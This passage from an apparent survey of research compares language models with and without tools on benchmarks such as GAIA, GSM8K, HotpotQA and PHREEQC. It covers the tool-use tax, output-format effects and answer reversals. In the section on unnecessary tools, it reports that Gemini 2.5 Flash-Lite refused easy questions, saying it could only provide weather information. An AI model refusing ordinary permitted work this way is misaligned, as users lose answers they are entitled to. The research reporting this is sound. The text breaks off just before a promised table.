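The paper's training statistics are the closest substitute for a direct test of GPT-4 with tools. GPT-4 had search and code when it wrote Husky's training solutions, and 46% of its solutions for rewritten DROP questions and 51% of those for IIRC reached the right answer. Without tools, the same version of GPT-4 scored 22% and 28% on the test questions. The two sets of figures cover different questions and may have been marked differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that GPT-4 with tools would have beaten Husky on both datasets. The statistics don't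 help with HuskyQA, because they count all 1,350 training solutions as correct.

### The same models with and without tools

Later, *WebAggregator* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) directly compared six models working alone with the same models working as agents that could search, browse pages, read files and run code. It used the 103 text-only questions from GAIA and its own set of 159 new questions, WebAggregatorQA. GPT-4.1 marked the answers. The table gives percentages for four of the models, all from 2025.

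| Model | GAIA, no tools | GAIA, with tools | WebAggregatorQA, no tools | WebAggregatorQA, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.3 | 60.2 | 6.8 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.7 | 43.7 | 5.6 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.7 | 40.8 | 1.9 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 18.4 | 1.9 | 9.4 |

All six models did better with tools on both sets, and the two frontier models gained at least 20 points on each. This is strong evidence against treating a low score without tools as a failure to combine search and calculation. Dang and colleagues found the same pattern on GAIA.

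GAIA is a benchmark from 2023. According to the benchmark tracker Steel.dev, its 466 questions are designed to be conceptually simple for people. The organisers withhold the answers to 300 of them. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, Level 1 questions typically take one tool or a short chain of reasoning, Level 2 questions combine several tools, and Level 3 questions require long plans with many intermediate actions.

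In June 2026 that page listed 15 agents, and the best had an accuracy of 79.2%. *HAL*, Princeton University's general leaderboard for agents, has paused adding new models, so newer systems may well do better than those listed. The most accurate agent's stated confidence was a poor guide to which of its answers were right, scoring 0.57 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance.

GAIA is hard mainly because its tasks are long. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 with tools correctly answered 72% of Level 1 questions, 58% of Level 2 and 33% of Level 3. The Level 3 figure is only 4 out of 12 questions, but the six other untrained models they ran with tools also did worst on Level 3.

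### More specialised sources, about the same score

Many practical questions depend on sources that are hard to reach through web search, such as company filings, drug databases or maps. Some questions in VAKRA combine calls to software services (APIs) with document search. *InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 621 tasks and 77 tools, covering medicine and biology, finance, maps, video and the web. Some of the tasks cross several of these fields. In one task, the agent has to identify a clinical trial from the type of bacteria it tests and the position of one of its Chicago sites relative to a highway. The benchmark tests combining sources more than arithmetic, although agents also have a Python interpreter.

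Du and colleagues used one AI agent to plan each task and others to gather facts with the specialised tools. Another agent, with only web search, then tried to solve the draft task. If a single clue revealed the answer, the system made that clue vaguer or merged it with another, and repeated the process until the agent could no longer solve the task with web search alone. Human annotators checked and revised the resulting tasks.

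Web search was still of some use despite these safeguards. With only a web-search tool and the Python interpreter, GPT-5 got 38.2% of the tasks right, the highest score among 14 models in that setting. Du and colleagues also graded smaller parts of each task, and GPT-5 passed 67.5% of those checks, so it often satisfied some of the clues without finding the answer that fits them all.

They then compared web search with the specialised tools. GLM-4.5 is an open Chinese model. Scores are percentages.

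| Field (number of tasks) | GPT-5, web search | GPT-5, specialised tools | GLM-4.5, web search | GLM-4.5, specialised tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps (135) | 33 | 40 | 24 | 30 |
| Medicine and biology (83) | 53 | 43 | 28 | 35 |
| Video (100) | 36 | 46 | 24 | 25 |
| Web (100) | 29 | 32 | 11 | 7 |
| Finance (100) | 41 | 30 | 22 | 20 |
| Several fields (103) | 42 | 40 | 15 | 13 |
| All (621) | 38.2 | 38.6 | 20.6 | 21.5 |

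The totals are nearly equal, but results in individual subjects changed greatly in both directions. The specialised tools helped with maps and video because these require structured data, such as distances and video details, that web pages seldom supply. GPT-5 did worse with the tools in medicine and finance.

Du and colleagues attribute the small overall gain to agents' poor use of the tools. They found that 22.4% of failures with specialised tools came from choosing the wrong tool or calling it incorrectly, and that most tool calls returned nothing useful. But in the single-field tests, the specialised tools replaced general web search, which may be why GPT-5 lost points in medicine and finance. Agents had all the tools only on tasks that cross several fields, and there GPT-5 solved just two fewer of the 103 tasks. A better test would give agents web search both with and without the specialised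 tools.

When GPT-5 had only web search, its most common error was failing to find the necessary information (39.6% of errors). Overgeneralising from the evidence accounted for another 28.2%, and gaps in reasoning for only 5.9%.

### Every page visited, wrong answer

Wang and colleagues used their own questions and reached a different conclusion. They argue that research agents are limited by their ability to combine facts rather than their ability to find them.

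WebAggregatorQA is designed to make combining information hard. To create each question, an agent starts from one web page, explores related pages and files, and writes a question whose answer appears on none of them. Finding the answer takes an operation such as filtering a list, comparing changes over time or calculating a statistic. One example asks for the standard deviation of playoff win percentages among Cleveland Cavaliers head coaches who have won at least one playoff game. The agent being tested must find the full list of coaches, drop those without a playoff win, collect the playoff records of the rest and calculate the standard deviation.

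This process produced nearly 10,000 questions, mostly for training. Annotators spent about three hours on each question in the test set, removing ambiguities and adding reasoning steps. GPT-5 had the best score on a single attempt, 28.9%, answering one more question correctly than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Wang and colleagues then picked out the runs in which an agent had visited every reference page for its question. Even in these runs, both models failed more often than they succeeded. Claude answered correctly in 42.1% of its 38 such runs, and GPT-4.1 in a third of its 30.

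One of their transcripts shows how this can happen. The question asks in which year the largest number of current trustees of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University joined its board, and how many of them have received a particular aviation award. The agent opened the trustees' profiles one by one. The chairman's profile lists him as a member since 1999 and chair since 2014, but the agent recorded 2014 as the year he joined. It also miscounted the award winners and answered three instead of two. In another transcript, the agent cut a list of countries to the top 200 before comparing it with other lists, and so ended up with no countries.

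These errors are easy to miss because the agent used the right sources. A check that only confirms which pages it visited would pass the trustee answer. A model answering alone could make the same mistake with a profile in its prompt, but it wouldn't first have to copy figures from about 20 pages into its own table.

However, the runs don't show that combining facts is the main limit. Claude got 45 of the 159 questions right. If the 38 selected runs are part of that total, they include 22 of its 114 failures, or about a fifth. In the other failures, Claude hadn't visited all the reference pages. It may have found some of the same facts elsewhere, as it must have done for most of its correct answers, but missing information could still explain many of the failures. This would fit Du and colleagues' finding that failed searches were the most common problem.

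Claude scored 42.1% on the questions for which it had found the reference pages itself, although Wang and colleagues describe this in their introduction as its score with all the reference material provided. Those questions may not be typical. Giving every model the same pages for all 159 questions would separate the two causes much better.

Training can improve how agents combine facts. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on GPT-4.1's successful solutions to their other questions. Its score on WebAggregatorQA rose from 9.4% to 16.4%, while its total tool calls fell from 2,004 to 928. As with Husky, some of this gain could come from familiarity with the type of question. But the trained model also improved from 18.4% to 42.7% on GAIA, which other researchers wrote, and came within a point of GPT-4.1 with tools.

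## What the tool-calling format costs

All six models Wang and colleagues tested did better with tools on questions that depend on facts from the web. When a model can already answer a question alone, a tool adds little, and calling it may make the answer worse.

Most agents use function calling, in which the model writes each tool call in a fixed structure, usually JSON (a text format made of labelled fields). In an experiment from April 2026, researchers tried to measure how much accuracy models lose by working this way, a loss they called the "tool-use tax".

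### The tool-use tax experiment

The researchers tested Alibaba's open models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on 500 school maths problems from GSM8K and 357 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA. The prompts already contained the supporting facts, and the agents' tool for GSM8K was a calculator.

GPT-4o-mini wrote distracting sentences to put around those facts. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to give the total (72). The models saw each question in its original form and with four kinds of added text:

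- general background, such as a remark that clips sell in bulk at seasonal events;
- the same facts in other words;
- similar facts about someone else, such as a man called Marcus who sold clips last summer;
- vague or unconfirmed statements, such as a report that Natalia sold clips to some friends.

Each score below averages all five versions, so a GSM8K score rests on 2,500 answers.

The experiment had seven conditions. Four of them form a chain from plain reasoning to a working agent:

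1. The model uses CoT, without tools.
2. The prompt changes to the function-calling style, but there are still no tools.
3. The model calls tools that return nothing useful.
4. The tools work.

If the scores in these conditions are s₁ to s₄, then

s₄ − s₁ = (s₂ − s₁) + (s₃ − s₂) + (s₄ − s₃).

The researchers read the three differences as the cost of the prompt style, the cost of the calling procedure and the gain from real tool results. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the sum is

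(84.84 − 85.44) + (30.64 − 84.84) + (52.08 − 30.64) = −0.60 − 54.20 + 21.44 = −33.36.

The model therefore scored 33 points lower with a working calculator than without one. The table shows the same calculation for every model, in percentage points.

| Questions and model | CoT score | Score with working tools | Prompt style | Calling procedure | Tool results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
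| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 85.44 | 52.08 | −0.60 | −54.20 | +21.44 | −33.36 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 91.40 | 75.76 | −12.84 | −27.64 | +24.84 | −15.64 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | 90.72 | 76.60 | −3.96 | −37.92 | +27.76 | −14.12 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 74.79 | 72.32 | −3.87 | −14.23 | +15.63 | −2.47 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 84.15 | 83.03 | −0.17 | −1.91 | +0.96 | −1.12 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 87.06 | 86.44 | −1.40 | −0.79 | +1.57 | −0.62 |

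CoT won in all six comparisons, but the HotpotQA gaps are small. GPT-4.1-mini's comes to 11 answers out of 1,785.

Distracting text can't be the main cause of the lower scores with tools, although the researchers present the result as a weakness that such text exposes. On the original GSM8K problems, which have no added distractors, Qwen3-4B scored 91.0% with CoT and 51.2% with tools, a wider gap than the average. The other two models also had wider gaps than average on GSM8K.

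### Perfect results and clean evidence

Two further conditions each removed one difficulty. The first took the distractors out of the prompt, which changed the agents' GSM8K scores by +0.40 points for Qwen3-4B, +3.96 for Qwen3-32B and −0.60 for GPT-4.1-mini. This again suggests that distractors weren't the main problem.

In the other, the calculator returned the correct final answer whatever the agent asked it to calculate. The two Qwen models then scored 89.20% and 93.40% on GSM8K, slightly above their CoT scores. GPT-4.1-mini reached only 82.24%, still 8 points below its CoT score. It may have reasonably rejected results that didn't match its requests, as it might if it asked for half of 48 and got 72.

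The remaining condition limited agents to one round of tool calls. It changed GSM8K scores by less than 5 points because most runs involved only one or two calls.

### Symptoms and sources of failure

The researchers sorted the agents' failures into six types, A to F. Types B and E were rare. The others, with their shares of failed GSM8K answers, were as follows.

| Type of failure | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B |
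|---|---|---|
| A: too little calculation | 58.4% | 69.8% |
| C: drifting from the relevant evidence | 23.5% | 15.5% |
| D: misusing or misreporting the tool's result | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| F: a plan that doesn't fit the problem | 16.3% | 8.9% |

When the calculator supplied the answer, types A and F disappeared, and type D, failure to use a result, grew from 11 of Qwen3-4B's answers to about 177. Type D had been rare partly because agents seldom had a correct result to use.

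Type A looks like weak reasoning. The researchers traced each failure back along the chain of conditions to find where it began. If the model had also failed with CoT, they counted it as a genuine reasoning failure. Otherwise, they attributed the failure to the first change after which the model got the question wrong.

On GSM8K, the models had answered most of the failed questions correctly with CoT. The share was 69.7% for GPT-4.1-mini, 75.8% for Qwen3-32B and 79.4% for Qwen3-4B. The calling procedure was the largest single cause, accounting for 44.6%, 45.5% and 58.7% of all failures, respectively. On HotpotQA, between 63% and 77% of failures were genuine.

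These shares separate the losses and gains that the net gap combines. When Qwen3-4B moved from CoT to working tools, about 951 of its 2,500 GSM8K answers changed from right to wrong, and only about 117 changed from wrong to right. A question that a model gets right without tools and wrong with them is called an answer reversal.

One weakness of the tracing method is that it counts the answers a change made wrong but not those it corrected. For GPT-4.1-mini on HotpotQA, it attributes 28.5% of failures, or about 69 answers, to the prompt style, but the net loss at that step was 25. Some of those 69 answers may simply vary from run to run.

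### How much the tools duplicated

The researchers then asked why working results, worth more than 20 points on GSM8K, didn't make up for the loss. They took the questions that an agent got right with working tools and wrong with useless ones. Capability overlap is the share of these apparent tool wins that the model also solves with CoT:

capability overlap = tool wins also solved with CoT ÷ all tool wins.

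Qwen3-4B had 673 such wins on GSM8K, and CoT solved 603 (89.6%) of them. Only the other 70 seem to have needed the calculator. The researchers conclude that when a tool mostly repeats what a model can do alone, its gains are redundant but the drawbacks of calling it remain.

| Questions and model | Tool wins | Also solved with CoT | Overlap | CoT score on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 673 | 603 | 89.6% | 85.4% |
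| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 669 | 629 | 94.0% | 91.4% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | 780 | 744 | 95.4% | 90.7% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 332 | 292 | 88.0% | 74.8% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 58 | 39 | 67.2% | 84.2% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 57 | 32 | 56.1% | 87.1% |

The last column gives a baseline for the overlap. If the questions won with tools were a random sample, the overlap would equal the CoT score. On GSM8K, the overlap is only 3 to 5 points higher, so it mostly reflects how well the models already did on these problems. For the two stronger models on HotpotQA, it is far below the CoT score, so tools helped more often where CoT had failed. But this finding is based on fewer than 60 wins per model.

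The measure also depends on the condition with useless tools. If anything makes that condition unfairly hard, tools will seem to have helped on easy questions, and CoT solves most of those.

### Asking the agent to check again

The researchers built a small classifier called G-STEP to recover some of the losses. When the agent is about to answer, G-STEP uses 120 features of the run to estimate the probability that the agent should continue. If the probability is at least 5%, the harness prompts the agent to recheck the evidence and call the tool again. A variant first prompts the agent to reason in words.

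The researchers trained G-STEP on about half of the questions and tested it on the rest. It raised Qwen3-4B's score on GSM8K from 50.64% to 69.12%. The variant reached 74.88%, closing about three quarters of the gap to CoT. It closed 23% of the gap for Qwen3-32B and 5% for GPT-4.1-mini. On HotpotQA there was little lost accuracy to recover, and Qwen3-32B didn't improve.

No version of the agent beat CoT on either question set, so the better fix for these questions was not to use the tool. The extra gain from reasoning in words also suggests that the original agent wasn't reasoning enough before it answered.

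### What the large loss measures

Any four scores would satisfy the equation above because the middle terms cancel, so it can't show that the calling procedure caused the 54-point loss. Several other things changed at the same step.

The agents had to make a tool call first, whether or not they needed one. Their prompt also told them to use the calculator for all arithmetic and never to do it themselves. That instruction probably still applied when the calculator returned nothing useful, in which case a model could not finish the problem without disobeying the prompt.

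JSON itself is probably not the cause, since the CoT prompt also required it. But the tool prompt put the answer before the reasoning, the reverse of the CoT prompt's order, which left the agent less room to work through the problem before giving a number.

A useless result can also mislead an agent. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested agents whose tools returned corrupted results, including a search that named "11" as the German chancellor. The models solved 85.2% to 93.6% of the problems without tools. With the corrupted tools, they adopted the corrupted result on 49.1% to 60.2% of the questions they could answer correctly on their own. The errors were deliberate, so the figures don't apply directly here, but they show that an agent may give up a correct answer because it relies on the tool.

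The total gap is the same however one divides it. All three models did much worse on GSM8K when given a working calculator and this prompt. The experiment is good evidence against setting up an agent that way, but weaker evidence against function calling in general, because GSM8K hardly needs a calculator and none of the three models was a leading one in April 2026.

### Room to reason before the call

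In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested the effect of the function-calling format separately from the usefulness of the tool. The function only received the model's answer, so it could not help with the problem or return a misleading result. The table shows how GPT-4o-mini did on 100 of the hardest MATH problems in June 2026.

| How the model had to answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Free text with CoT | 60% |
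| The provider's JSON mode | 51% |
| A long JSON form with many fields | 34% |
| A compulsory function call | 10% |
| An optional function call | 57% |
| Reasoning first, then a call in a second round | 59% |

When the function call was required, the model usually wrote only the arguments and no reasoning. When the call was optional, the model used the function on only 8 problems, so its 57% score mostly shows that it did well by avoiding the function. GPT-4o's results are better evidence that a model can reason and call a function in the same response. It wrote both text and a function call in 70 of 100 responses and scored 57%, compared with 56% for CoT. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88% with text plus a call and 87% with CoT.

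This fits the tool-use tax experiment well, because its agents also had to start with a call, and suggests that much of their loss came from skipping the reasoning. Fan also compared JSON with free text on GSM8K, and no model lost more than 4 points, so formatting is unlikely to explain a loss of 28 to 54 points.

### Which models pay for structured answers

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) asked models to put their reasoning and answers into simple structured fields. Requiring JSON lowered accuracy on GSM8K by as much as 27.3 points, according to *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025).

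In newer results, the effect of requiring a format depends heavily on the model. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on maths, science and logic in four formats, with extended thinking switched off. Asking for a format lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 5.8 points on average, and Qwen3-8B's by 6.6. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano scored slightly higher with a format.

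Most of the loss came from asking the model for structured output. Software that forces the output into valid JSON added little further loss for the open models. Letting a model answer freely and then reformat its answer significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their figures to function calling, where the structure is part of what makes a call correct, not just how it is presented.

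Fan found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about the same on the hard MATH problems with JSON (88.7%) as with CoT (89.3%). On harder competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.0% with JSON and 96.2% with CoT. That difference is seven problems out of 133 and could be due to chance. Fan argues that formatting lowers accuracy only when a problem is already difficult for the model.

Two of Fan's other findings complicate this explanation. Haiku 4.5 dropped from 88.7% to 52.5% with the long JSON form, mostly because it hit its output limit. With four times the limit, it scored 84.0%. Sonnet 4.6 first scored 93% with the long form, but only 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated the test. Fan blames a change in the provider's service, but the rerun makes it less certain that the long form doesn't lower Sonnet's scores.

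Fan also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 settings. Together, these studies don't support the idea that structured output lowers every model's performance by a fixed amount.

### Tools that interfere without a call

A tool can lower a score even if the model never calls it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 easy questions, first without a tool and then with a tool for a related task. For example, models had to find the indefinite integral of x² while they had a tool for definite integrals. The tool couldn't supply the answer, and the prompt neither encouraged nor discouraged its use.

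| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, unnecessary tool | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Without tools, Flash-Lite could name the anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed. Given a weather lookup, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it was allowed to answer. Because it made no call, this problem differs from both a formatting error and a misleading tool result.

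Adding one sentence about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's score from 23.4% to 64.4%, but such an instruction also made models use the tool less when they needed it. With a successful tool call earlier in the conversation, models recovered 410 of the 1,056 correct answers they had lost when the tool was added, but lost 232 others.

Each model answered each question only once, but chance can't plausibly explain losses of 34 to 76 points. The near-perfect scores of Grok and GPT-OSS show that the problem is avoidable. Flash-Lite would score highly on a benchmark that only checks whether an agent avoids unnecessary calls, even though it refused to answer most of the questions.

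*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) also reports losses of between 3.29% and 14.48% when models are given access to tools on questions they can solve from internal knowledge. Part of such a loss may come from the choice of questions. If researchers select questions that a model already answers well without tools, its score can fall much further than it can rise.

### JSON, plain words or code

Johnson and colleagues at the company PokketCoach replaced JSON tool calls with a plain list on which the model marks each tool yes or no. Across ten models, the share of requests for which the model picked exactly the right tools rose from 69.1% to 87.5%. GPT-5 improved from 85.9% to 92.2%.

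However, the plain-language prompt also told models to think before choosing and made them consider every tool in turn. The improvement may come more from those steps than from the absence of JSON. The test also used only 32 user messages and tools that took no arguments. A calculator needs arguments, so a yes or no can't replace the calls in the tool-use tax experiment.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared JSON calls with calls written as Python code, using 309 tasks from the function-calling benchmark BFCL and 14 models released up to July 2026. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the models. GPT-5.6-Sol improved from 72.2% with JSON to 82.8% with code, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.8% with both.

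For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, code lowered the score by 20 to 27 points. These models often wrote the characters for a line break instead of starting a new line, so the program crashed. Many of the smaller differences between formats are within the margin of error, which is about 4 or 5 points for each score.

BFCL counts correct tool names and arguments, not correct answers to a reasoning problem. A model that writes better calls might still answer wrongly afterwards, or might solve the problem without any call. But these results show that the best format varies by model, so an experiment that uses one format for every model may overstate how much tool calling hurts some of them.

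### Costs and gains in newer agents

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) applies the idea of capability overlap to coding agents. It compares three sets of tools in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Some agents had their normal file-editing tools, some used mainly a command line, and some could only run code. Success rates differed by less than 3 points, but costs varied more. For Claude Code, using code alone cost 24.6% less than the cheapest alternative on calculation tasks and 14.4% more on software repairs, though the increase on repairs may be due to chance.

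Every agent in that study could still run code or commands, so the tools were partly interchangeable. The results show that developers may be able to simplify a set of tools without losing accuracy, but they don't show what a model would do with no tools.

Zhou, Li and colleagues came closer to addressing that question in *AlphaDiana* (October 2026). They ran newer open models in existing harnesses, then removed the tool descriptions and related instructions but left the rest of each harness in place. Testing two models on two sets of questions gave four comparisons per harness. Average accuracy fell in three of the four comparisons with ZeroClaw but rose in three with OpenCode.

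The clearest example of lower accuracy with tools is Kimi-K2.6 in OpenCode on AIME 26, a set of 30 competition maths problems. Over four attempts at each problem, it gave 104 correct answers out of 120 with the tools and 116 without them. But it solved all 30 problems at least once with the tools, compared with 29 without them. It was therefore less consistent with the tools, though they may have helped it solve one more problem. Zhou and colleagues removed the instructions along with the tools, so either could be responsible for these differences.

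The benefits of tool calling outweigh the drawbacks of its format when a problem needs far more calculation than GSM8K does. *MathConstraint* (2026) tested models on 329 problems that require finding an arrangement that satisfies a list of constraints. With a Python tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 18.5% to 70.5%. In 60% of its calls, the model used simple loops to try possibilities one by one, which soon becomes impractical in written reasoning.

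## Questions gained and lost when a model is given tools

Claude Sonnet 4.6's gain on *MathConstraint* is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many answers changed from wrong to right with the Python tool and how many from right to wrong. To count both, researchers run a model on the same questions with and without tools and compare the results question by question, a method called paired comparison.

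### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a model answers 100 questions both ways, with these invented results.

| | Right with tools | Wrong with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right without tools | 50 (kept) | 10 (reversed) |
| Wrong without tools | 15 (gained) | 25 (wrong both ways) |

The model scores 60% without tools and 65% with them. Only two of the four cells affect the difference:

change in score = (gained − reversed) ÷ all questions = (15 − 10) ÷ 100 = 5 points.

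The 10 reversals here are 10% of all questions but 17% of those the model could already answer. Papers use both denominators, so their rates are easy to confuse.

A small difference in score can conceal many changed answers in real results too. In the test of unnecessary tools, a successful tool call earlier in the conversation lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by only 17 answers out of 500. According to counts from Paturi and colleagues, the model gained 64 correct answers and lost 81.

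Some reversals are due to chance. Suppose a model gets a question right with probability p without tools and q with them. In one run of each, the question looks like a reversal with probability p(1 − q) and like a gain with probability q(1 − p). The difference is

p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q,

so the chance flips cancel out in the average score. They don't cancel out in the count of reversals. If p and q are both 0.5, the tools make no difference, yet a quarter of such questions look like reversals and another quarter like gains. A single pair of runs therefore tends to overstate both.

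### A chemistry simulator

PHREEQC is an open-source program that simulates chemical reactions in water. For *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 four-option questions based on 21 simulations. To answer one, an agent has to write an input file, run the simulator, find the right number in the output and save a letter from A to D, all within 24 steps. The output can exceed 800,000 characters, so in the main version the agent at first saw only a list of section headings with line numbers, then chose which parts to open.

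The table shows the results from July 2026. The last three columns compare the agent with the model's immediate answers, without written reasoning.

| Model | Best score without tools | Score with simulator | Kept | Gained | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.0% | 84.0% | 64 | 104 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 83.5% | 70 | 97 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 72.5% | 35 | 110 | 19 |
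| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 54.0% | 31 | 77 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 54.0% | 46 | 62 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 23.5% | – | – | – |

The simulator raised the scores of five of the six models by 15.0 to 41.5 points, whereas longer reasoning through chain of thought (CoT) changed these models' scores by at most 8 points in either direction.

With tools, GPT-5.1 gained 62 correct answers and lost 32, a net gain of 30. Zhang and colleagues conclude that using the simulator turned knowledge the weaker GPT models already had into errors. Their counts suggest that some of the lost answers may instead have been lucky guesses. Without tools or written reasoning, the models scored between 27% and 42%, and guessing would give 25%. Some also favoured one letter. Sonnet chose C for 101 questions, although C was correct for only 48.

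If the questions a model answers correctly alone are mostly lucky guesses, its agent should do no better on them than on the rest. The results were close to this. With the simulator, Opus solved 83% of the questions it had answered correctly alone and 84% of those it had answered wrongly. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 59% and 51%.

GPT-5.1 was also inconsistent across four runs with the simulator, answering 118 of the 200 questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. Many of its 32 reversals therefore probably came from lucky guesses or chance failures rather than lost knowledge.

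Gemini 3 Flash's score dropped for a different reason. On 117 questions it used all 24 steps without answering, and it gave 32 answers that the marking software couldn't read. Of the 50 answers the software could mark, 47 were right. Zhang and colleagues then had the simulator return its output directly, cut to 100,000 characters. Gemini's median number of file-reading calls fell from nine to two, and it ran out of steps on only 57 questions. Its score rose to 47.0%, though its accuracy on marked answers barely changed.

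The simpler interface also raised GPT-5.1's score by 9.5 points and GPT-5.2's by 7.5, while the three strongest models did slightly worse with it. Strong models can run out of steps too. In Anthropic's own Claude Code harness, with a limit of 20 turns, Sonnet 4.6 solved 30 of 50 sampled questions, and 10 of its 20 failures were runs that ended without an answer.

### Higher averages, with one answer in six lost

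In November 2026, Pan, Yan and colleagues counted reversals on a much larger scale in *ReVision*. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 11,572 questions about images, both without tools and with web search, page visits and Python.

| Question set | Questions | Score without tools | Score with tools | Reversed (share of all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSVQA | 1,378 | 64.91% | 66.57% | 11.18% |
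| EXAMS-V | 3,565 | 65.96% | 68.94% | 13.32% |
| MSEarth-MCQ | 2,785 | 65.50% | 68.37% | 7.47% |
| VisualSimpleQA | 500 | 55.16% | 65.55% | 9.00% |
| WikiVQABench | 344 | 74.42% | 75.98% | 6.40% |
| WorldVQA | 3,000 | 36.27% | 36.32% | 7.27% |
| All | 11,572 | 57.81% | 60.13% | 9.70% |

With tools, the model's average score rose on all six sets, but it answered incorrectly about 1,120 questions that it had got right without them, or roughly one in six of those it had got right. On WorldVQA, it lost about 218 correct answers this way, but its score changed by only 0.05 points, so it must have gained about as many as it lost.

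Some of the changes counted in these rates are due to chance. Four of the six sets are multiple choice, where a lucky guess that isn't repeated can look like a reversal. The average gains are also uncertain. On EXAMS-V, the score with tools had a standard deviation of 3.5 points over three runs, more than the 3-point gain.

One possible reason for the real losses is that the model reasoned less. With tools, it wrote 60.5% to 89.8% less reasoning per turn, and less in total on five of the six sets. This fits the evidence that forcing a model to call functions lowers accuracy by cutting out reasoning, but Pan and colleagues don't claim that shorter reasoning caused the reversals.

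They then added an optional action that calls the same model again, without tools, to re-examine the image and the evidence so far. The score over all questions rose to 64.67%. Some of this improvement came just from offering the action. On VisualSimpleQA, a version of the action that returned only a placeholder produced 5.45 of the 7.51 points gained.

Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026), in *R²*, reduced the effect of chance flips by running each question several times with and without tools before classifying it. Their tools let Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, crop and enlarge parts of an image. With tools, the average score across seven benchmarks rose from 57.15% to 63.31%, although the score fell on two of them. The tools clearly helped on no more than 12.44% of the questions in any benchmark.

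The balance can be much more favourable. On *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of searching crowded images, GPT-5.4 with tools correctly answered 75 questions it had missed without them, but got 20 wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

### Solved with tools, or because of them

An agent may call a tool and then answer correctly even though the tool didn't help. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, where an agent is asked to name the material of a glove in a street-food photo. It writes code that reloads and displays the same photo, then answers. A model without tools gets the question right on the first attempt.

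A June 2026 study tested two open agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which write code to edit images or do calculations. Across 15 benchmarks, the researchers took every question that an agent solved with tools available and checked whether it could also be solved without them. They tried the same agent, told not to write code, and a separate model that they had trained on similar data with no tool calls. Of the questions solved with tools, 93.2% of DeepEyesV2's and 96.0% of Thyme's were also solved in at least one of these two settings.

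Counting a success in either setting raises these figures. The separate percentages below follow from the detailed counts in the paper.

| Agent's successes | Same agent, no tools | Separate model, no tools | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2, all benchmarks | 85% | 84% | 93.2% |
| Thyme, all benchmarks | 91% | 86% | 96.0% |
| DeepEyesV2, TreeBench only | 54% | 69% | 81.5% |

Each extra setting can only add to the total. If two settings each solved an independent random half of an agent's successes, together they would cover 75%, and ten such settings would cover 99.9%. The 85% in the first column is therefore a better estimate than the 93.2% figure for the share of successes DeepEyesV2 would have kept without tools. It is also closer to the capability overlap in the tool-use tax experiment, which used a single setting without tools.

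Another weakness of Thyme's 96.0% is that at least 95% of its successes with tools available involved no tool call. It solved 16,934 questions but called a tool on only 804.

On questions where the agents called a tool, the calls made almost no net difference to accuracy. DeepEyesV2 answered 9.3% of these questions correctly only with tools and 9.4% correctly only without them. It was right both ways on 52.3% and wrong both ways on 29.0%. Thyme answered 4.5% correctly only with tools and 4.0% correctly only without them.

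Guo and colleagues don't conclude that tools are useless. Both agents mostly worked on images that the model could already see, so their results provide little evidence about tools that supply missing facts. Even on these tasks, 25.7% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved in MathVision, a set of difficult visual maths problems, went unsolved in both settings without tools.

### Weak models, strong models and teams

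On average, tools seem to help weak models most. In tests by Dang and colleagues, gpt-4o-mini gained far more overall than gpt-5-mini, but the results by subject show an important exception. The table gives the change in percentage points when each model moved from answering alone to using ReAct with the researchers' own toolbox.

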